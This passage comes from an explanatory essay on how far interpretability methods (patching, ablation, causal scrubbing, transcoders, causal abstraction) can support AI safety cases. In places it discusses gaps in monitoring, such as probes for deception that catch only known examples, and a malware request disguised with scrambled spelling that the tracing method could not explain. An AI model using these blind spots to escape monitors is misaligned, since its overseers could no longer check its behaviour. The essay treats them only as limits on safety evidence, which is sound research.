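Researchers disagree about how hard the top rung is to reach. Joshi and colleagues think patching generally falls short of it, because a counterfactual requires a model of how all the relevant variables depend on each other. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that we already have the causal model of a neural network, down to the last parameter, so we can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. Both seem right, but about different variables. Rerunning the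 prompt is enough to answer a question about an activation. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had classed the request as harmful, the researcher also has to show that the edit changed that classification and nothing else. In both cases the answer covers only one prompt, while an absence claim covers all of *X*.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact tells researchers where to edit the network to change it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

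The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one case, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the numbers representing the words "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time, and treated the layers that brought the probability back as the ones carrying the fact. They also used ROME, an editing method that alters one layer's weights, to replace the fact with a false one. They then compared the edit's success at a layer with the tracing result there.

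The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well an edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it may have left little to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closest to what a safety team would want. The choice of layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

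This result doesn't make causal tracing wrong. Hase and colleagues think it answers a different question, about where the network carries information during a run. But the result does undermine the common practice of confirming a localization by editing the part and seeing whether the behaviour changes, because editing a different part may work just as well.

### When other parts take over

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. McGrath and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time and compared its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and everything after it is free to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect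 was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output.

Later layers were compensating for the loss. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer than before, and some late MLPs that normally push the top answer down pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts at random during training, so dropout does not explain these backups, although it had earlier been suggested as the cause of such backups.

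Their toy example shows how misleading this can be. The input is *u*, one part computes *x* = *u*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. The backup *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u* and is *u* otherwise. If *u* is 4, the intact network outputs 4 + 0 = 4. Ablating *x* to zero gives 0 + 4 = 4, and ablating *f* instead gives 4 + 0 = 4. A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both changes the output to 0.

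Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect by removing single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from a step that rescales the residual stream before the logits are computed. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then magnifies what is left. So some self-repair is a side effect of rescaling rather than a backup mechanism, but it still offsets the effect of the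 ablation on the output.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports a related complication in more recent models, even when nothing is ablated. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The reversal also grows or shrinks with the strength of the previous layer's output. If the reversal depends on that output, ablating a layer probably also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the measured effect will understate what the ablated layer was adding.

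### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Conversely, patching can make a part look important when the network doesn't normally use it. This happens when researchers patch a direction (a weighted combination of a layer's activations) rather than a whole component.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The first activation is disconnected, so it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. Only the third normally carries *x* to the output. When the network runs on 3, the hidden activations are (3, 0, 3). Patching in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two activations equally, changes them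 to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Patching the third activation would have given the same output. The disconnected activation differs between the runs, and patching along the combined direction transfers part of that difference to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and earlier work had found that it uses the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names were the other way round. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8%. When they took out the disconnected part of the direction,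 patching the rest removed 13.5%. They also showed that edits like ROME's can work through a dormant pathway, which may be why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to hold them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusory under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. The first point has some merit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They say that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from different components,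 which is much less natural.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives some support to the second point. It proves that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will pick out such parts. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching one learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that training targeted the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They saw this pattern across fourteen models.

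So a large effect from a learned patch isn't good evidence that the network normally works that way. Dormant pathways still matter for safety, because an input in *X* that researchers haven't tried might activate them.

### Stress tests on newer models

Quirke asked whether several kinds of localization evidence together would show that an attention head carries a particular computation. Quirke tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, on tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers.

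In Qwen, ablating five attention heads impaired the addition and subtraction of clock times much more than it impaired other tasks. It lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to roughly 15% of what it was. Probes could decode information about the task from the heads, and restoring the leading head's own activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. If this head carried the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control in which both prompts asked for the same operation raised it by 1.338, so the patch was transferring general context rather than the instruction to add.

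No head Quirke examined passed all four tests. But the full transfer test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and a computation could be spread over parts that Quirke didn't patch, so Quirke doesn't conclude that these models lack transferable instructions.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, reaches a similar position in a different way. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue. In one model, a direction predicted the cue very accurately, and changing it had a clear effect that a random direction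 didn't match. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect evidently had nothing to do with which answer the cue named.

Eftekharizadeh insists that failing such a control shows only that use of the cue is "not established". Another direction, another layer or a more complicated encoding could still carry the cue. For the same reason, a safety team that looks for a dangerous mechanism and doesn't find one hasn't shown that the mechanism is absent.

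The older warnings mostly still hold. Learned patches still exaggerate effects in newer models, and the layer-by-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found do not make ablations any easier to interpret. They found none in GPT-2, so results from that model may be a poor guide to later ones. The finding about editing has a narrower basis, because Hase and colleagues used GPT-J and GPT2-XL and cautioned that larger models might differ. The models in Quirke's and Eftekharizadeh's experiments are also far smaller than the ones that most need a safety case.

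### Removing a part, or watching it

Suppose a developer finds a few attention heads that a model depends on when it gives instructions for making a nerve agent. After the developer deletes them, the model fails on all 500 test prompts. This is evidence that the heads contributed to the behaviour. But a different prompt may reach the same knowledge through other heads, and a capability includes what a model can do after modest further training. ROME could write a new fact into almost any layer of GPT-J, which suggests that someone with access to the weights could restore the missing knowledge in a layer the developer hadn't changed.

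Testing combinations of parts helps with backups, but large models have too many combinations to test them all. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more. Each test would also cover only the prompts the developer used.

Monitoring depends on a similar assumption. A monitor on one part of the network can catch every instance of a behaviour only if that part is active whenever the behaviour occurs, and the developer can check this only on known examples. This is one of the difficulties with probes for deception.

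Localization is better evidence that a capability is present. If a model always refuses but gives correct instructions after researchers change an activation, it has the capability, whether the change worked through the usual pathway or a dormant one.

If researchers ablate each part of the network in the exception example and test it on 1,000 random pairs, they will probably find the parts that add and conclude that the extra unit does nothing, because it is zero on every pair except (41, 87). If they already know about that pair, they can locate the error easily, because deleting the unit changes the answer to 15, which is correct. But they still won't know whether the network is now right on every pair. A second unit might cause an error on a pair they haven't tested, and they couldn't discover that by studying the first unit.

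## What does a circuit that reproduces the behaviour show?

Even if researchers have found parts that a behaviour depends on, those parts may not be enough to produce it. One way to check is to switch off the rest of the network and see whether the outputs stay the same. This test applies a standard called faithfulness, by which an explanation is good if it gives the same results as the model when run in its place. Researchers apply this standard to circuits, to hypotheses about what the parts of a circuit compute, and to substitute networks built from more readable parts. They usually report an average over a set of inputs. A high average is good evidence about how the model normally works, but it provides very little evidence about rare behaviour.

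### Faithful, complete and minimal

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues later used. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name, while others stop later heads from attending to it and another group copies the remaining name to the output.

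To run the circuit on its own, "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three different names. This keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name appears twice. The paper left all the MLPs running.

Let *M* be the whole network and *C* the circuit, and let *M* \ *K* be the network with a set of parts *K* knocked out in this way. *F* is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The three criteria are:

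- faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small;
- completeness: |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of parts in *C*;
- minimality: for every part *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other parts in *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

For the IOI circuit, *F*(*M*) was 3.56 and the faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's performance.

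The completeness criterion is meant to catch explanations that leave out backup circuits. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and either one can do the job. An explanation that mentions only the first is perfectly faithful. But if researchers knock out the first circuit, nothing in the explanation is left to do the job, yet the network performs as before. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads they had found copying the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

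They added those backup heads to the circuit, but couldn't test it against every *K*, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gaps were small when *K* was a random subset or a whole group of heads. A search that added heads to *K* one at a time to maximise the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original score (the same percentage as before, by coincidence). The circuit is therefore fairly faithful but, in the worst case found, badly incomplete. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

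Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. A comparison based on faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the worse explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of heads doesn't specify what each head computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduces a method for testing that as well. The researcher hypothesises which part of the network computes which quantity, and the algorithm swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

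Take a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C feed into part D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D reports whether either check succeeded, and C is irrelevant. The test runs as follows:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
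2. Pick another input that should give D the same value, say (2, 9, 1).
3. For A, pick an input whose first number, like the 2, is not above 3, say (1, 8, 6). Keep the 1 and take the other two numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them.
4. For B, pick an input whose second number, like the 9, is above 3, say (7, 5, 2). Keep the 5 and again take the other numbers from a random input.
5. For C, use its activation on a random input.
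6. Compute D from this patchwork and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
7. Repeat many times and average the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed network should do as well as the original. Redwood Research scores the scrubbed network's loss (a measure of error) on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

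The team tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial versions of the team's hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail. In another small model, the team tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. That account recovered only 35% of performance. A revised account that let information flow along more paths recovered 86%.

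The method can test only swaps between inputs in the dataset, and it can't distinguish two features that always occur together there. A false hypothesis can also pass the test. If some parts of a network counteract a crude rule of thumb, a hypothesis that leaves out those parts may make the rule look more successful than it is.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative. The scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and Shlegeris came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models. He now recommends judging interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks. That test is reasonable for choosing a research tool, but a developer who wants to rely on an explanation in a safety case still needs to know whether it is true.

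### Substitute networks

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. One response is to train a second network whose units are easier to label.

The simplest version is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list *a* = σ(*W*ₑ*x*), where *W*ₑ is a table of learned weights and σ sets most entries to zero. It then approximates the original list as *x̂* = *W*ₔ*a*, using a second table of learned weights. Training adjusts both tables to reduce the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², and either penalises active entries or keeps only the largest few. Each entry of *a* is a feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate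 it most. The error term *x* − *x̂* is the part of the activations that the features do not capture.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model had ten million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less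 than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, and errors in early layers compound in later ones.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add it back. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their original values. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is good. The local model would match just as well with a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere, because the error term would contain the MLP's entire output.

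Researchers read an attribution graph of the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. Because the full graph is enormous, software removes the nodes with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the original nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

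*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But they describe their published examples as success cases, and say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

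Some of the failures have a clear cause. When Haiku chose the correct end date for the Second World War from a multiple-choice list, the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Unusual prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards are among the cases a safety team most needs to explain.

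### More recent figures

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still reports that a full replacement picks the same token as the original model about 50% of the time. Other measures vary with the model and the test. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder at ByteDance for Qwen3-8B-Base. It left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained on average, and about 40% in the hardest middle layers.

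Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error term. The completeness score (unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion) gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. Zhuo and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 for a representative graph in the 2025 Anthropic work. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training these transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both much smaller than Qwen3-8B.

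*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. But the test used sets of only 50 prompts for each stage of a specific memory task, whereas the 50% figure comes from varied text with the easy tokens removed. Both figures can be right, and neither predicts agreement on an unfamiliar kind of input.

Low reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether a replacement's final predictions match the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built an alternative to transcoders by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a small correction to their combined output. It reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet its final predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders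 capture evidently makes no difference to behaviour. They also found that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron tend to reappear in a transcoder trained from a new random start, while the others vary much more. Some features in an attribution graph may therefore reflect the transcoder's training more than the model.

The explanation that people read can also differ from the one that gets the score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, mentions a study in which the circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller than the others they scored and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

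### How the measurement changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the IOI circuit again with slightly different methods. They varied whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between heads, whether they substituted averages or activations from another sentence, and whether they did so at every token or only at the ones the circuit left out. The original score was 87%. Their scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, to above 100%, where it favours the right name by a wider margin than the full network does. The method that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%.

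There may not always be one correct way to knock out the parts of a model outside the circuit, because the choice of knockout partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. For example, if researchers replace those parts' activations with zeros, the circuit has to include the mechanism that tells the model the next word is a name. If they use average activations from similar sentences instead, that information is still present, so the circuit can omit the mechanism.

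The score even depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 out of 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences, and they urge researchers to report the worst case too.

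*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single score with three statistical tests. The circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full network on a random prompt as to do worse. When the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full network's. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random.

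The researchers tested six published circuits. Two that programmers had written by hand into small transformers passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are fair. An induction circuit passed the second and third tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The IOI circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for completing ranges of years failed all three. The GPT-2 circuit for ranges of years lost little faithfulness when the researchers removed half its connections.

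Shi and colleagues found the circuits far more faithful than random circuits of the same size, so these results don't show that the circuits are imaginary. But even passing the first test would give only limited reassurance, because a circuit could pass by doing much better than the network on half the prompts and much worse on the other half.

### When the data change

An explanation can match a model almost perfectly on familiar data and then diverge on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets, then reduced the activations that determine where the second layer attends to only four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect,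 but the simplified model was often wrong.

A different simplification, in which the layer attends only to the highest-scoring token, erred in the other direction by doing slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. This error is more dangerous, because someone who had studied only the simplified version would expect the model to handle inputs on which it fails. Friedman and colleagues also found that simplifications of a model trained on Java were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

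Those models are tiny, but Ameisen and colleagues give much the same warning about their own method. A transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could still compute a different function from the model and have large errors on other data.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop for circuits found automatically in GPT-2. A circuit found on IOI sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of −0.62 on sentences with three. But it scored only 0.07 on the original sentences, so it was barely faithful to begin with.

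### Averages and rare failures

A circuit that agrees with the model on 99.9% of a billion tokens still disagrees on a million. Most of these disagreements may be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large". If the model also has a hidden mechanism that misbehaves once in every ten million tokens, it would account for at most 100 of the million disagreements, and the agreement rate would still round to 99.9% without them.

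A faithfulness score can still help bound how often a model fails, but testing the model directly can give the same bound. Suppose a replacement *g* agrees with the model *f* on a share 1 − ε of inputs drawn from *D*, and someone has shown that *g* never gives a bad output. Then *f* can give a bad output only where it disagrees with *g*, so its failure rate on *D* is at most ε. To estimate ε, the evaluator has to run *f* on inputs from *D*. If *f* and *g* agree on all *n* inputs tested, the upper bound on ε is about 3/*n*. The evaluator could instead check *f*'s outputs on those *n* inputs and, after finding no bad ones, put the same bound on the failure rate without a replacement model.

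An explanation is more useful for deciding what to test. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on spotting the repeated name should make mistakes when both names appear twice. When they tested such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but it exposed the kind of failure that a safety team wants help finding. Error terms can help in a similar way. For the disguised malware request, they at least made it clear that the explanation didn't cover the prompt.

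Neither kind of help is available in the exception example. The simplest explanation of that network is that it adds modulo 113. This rule reproduces the network's output on 99.992% of inputs, but it omits the only fact that matters, the network's error on 41 + 87.

Wang and colleagues' other criteria don't expose the omission. Suppose the circuit is every part of the network except the extra unit, *F* is accuracy, the unit reads the two input numbers directly, and knocking it out sets it to zero. Then whichever other parts a researcher knocks out, the circuit and the network can differ only on (41, 87), so the completeness gap is at most 1 in 12,769. If the researcher adds the unit to the circuit, the unit fails the minimality test, because removing it never changes accuracy by more than that.

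Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that the unit is irrelevant. To test the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on a randomly chosen pair. Once in 12,769 runs, on average, that pair is (41, 87) and the unit switches on. If this spoils the network's sum, the scrubbed network gets each pair wrong once in 12,769 runs. The original network always gets (41, 87) wrong and every other pair right, so the two have the same average accuracy.

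## What does causal abstraction add?

A circuit can match a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that also tests the intermediate steps. Researchers write down an algorithm, specify which of the network's activations stand for each of the algorithm's variables, and check that changing a variable has the same effect on the algorithm as changing the matching activations has on the network. If they could check every input, a match would justify an absence claim, but with a language model they can check only a sample. And if they are free to choose any correspondence between activations and variables, they can find a perfect match even in a network that has learned nothing.

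### Matching a network to an algorithm

The definition treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the low-level model *L*, the variables are the network's activations. In the high-level model *H*, they are quantities a person would recognise, such as whether two shapes are the same. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced the main version of the definition in 2019. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended it to variables spread over many neurons.

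Researchers divide the activations into groups, one for each variable in *H*, plus a group of leftovers that the algorithm ignores. For each group, they specify which value of the variable a given set of activations stands for. This gives a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a second map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* under these maps if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

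τ(*L* run under *i*) = *H* run under ω(*i*).

On the left, the researchers intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The two results must match on the intermediate variables as well as the output.

In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair match (variable *P*) and whether the second pair match (variable *Q*), then answers yes if *P* and *Q* agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this. In a simplified version, each object is a 0 or a 1. For the first pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂, two units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Their sum, *d*₁, is 0 if the pair match and 1 if they differ. Two more units do the same for the second pair,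 giving *d*₂. The rest of the network computes |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂) and answers yes unless the result is positive.

### Interchange interventions

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. In this network it runs as follows:

1. Choose a base input, say (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair match and the second don't, so the answer is no.
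2. Choose a source input, say (1, 0, 1, 1). Here only the second pair match, so the answer is also no.
3. Run the algorithm on the source and note that *P* is "different". Run it on the base with *P* set to that value. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm answers yes.
4. Run the network on the source and record the two units for the first pair, which are (1, 0).
5. Run the network on the base, but replace those units' values, (0, 0), with (1, 0). Now *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1, the result is −1.98, and the network answers yes.
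6. Compare the two answers. They agree.

The network answered no to both inputs when left alone, so it can't have passed by repeating the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. For a base *b* and source *s* drawn from a chosen distribution, and a variable *V* to be swapped,

IIA = 𝔼[ **1**{ *L*(*b*; *V* from *s*) = *H*(*b*; *V* from *s*) } ],

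where **1**{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test only compares ordinary outputs. In the original version, with three shapes instead of two numbers, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations in which *P* and *Q* come from two different sources. Geiger and colleagues checked that their network matches the algorithm on all of them.

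Beckers and others proposed a version of approximate abstraction that uses the largest disagreement under any intervention instead of an average. This is closer to what an absence claim requires, but testing a sample of interventions can't put an upper limit on the largest disagreement.

### Variables spread over many neurons

The hand-built network keeps each variable in its own units, but trained networks often don't. Suppose a network stores two quantities as a point on a plane, with the quantities' axes tilted 20 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then holds a mixture of the two, so changing one neuron changes both quantities. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates them.

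Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation automatically. The researchers choose a layer and decide how many coordinates should hold each variable. For each pair of base and source inputs, they rotate the activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish. They use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's more often, while keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

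*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an example of this in a network trained to compare pairs. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons until they applied a rotation to the network's activations.

### What swapping rules out

Two algorithms that always give the same answers can still imply different results for a swap. A rival algorithm for the pairs task might store the first object, rather than whether the first pair match, and work out everything else in a single step. Take the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 0, 1, 1). The first pair match in both, so on the original hypothesis, copying the two units from source to base should leave the answer at no. If the units held the first object, copying them would turn the base's first pair into (0, 1), so neither pair would match and the answer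 would become yes. The units are (0, 0) in both runs, so the answer stays at no, which shows that they don't hold the first object.

No test of ordinary outputs could have shown this. Causal abstraction also excludes the exception network's table of answers, which has no intermediate variables to swap. But it excludes these only if researchers are limited in how they may match activations to variables.

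### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map. The definition itself permits any reversible one, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction the standard is trivial. Take any network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs. There is always a map under which the two agree on every interchange intervention, provided that:

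- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
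- the network performs the task correctly on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The proof works because the map can be arbitrarily complex. Each layer's activations identify the input, so the map can recover that input, compute any variable in the algorithm, and put its value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a researcher swaps that coordinate's value, the map can translate the result back into activations that happen to produce the predicted answer. The map therefore computes the algorithm, while the network only needs to preserve the information about the input and be able to produce each answer.

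The researchers also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it doesn't cover those models, and this result is separate evidence that the map itself can produce a match. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

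Flexible maps can also erase apparent findings. In a small network trained to compare pairs, a linear map matched the algorithm much less closely at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the variables in a usable form there. The difference between layers disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used a non-linear map.

They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a match means nothing. There is no agreed rule for choosing something in between. Linear maps gave more sensible results on Pythia, where their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may have been learning part of the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard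 say that nobody has yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but anyone who uses it in a safety case would need to state it.

### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

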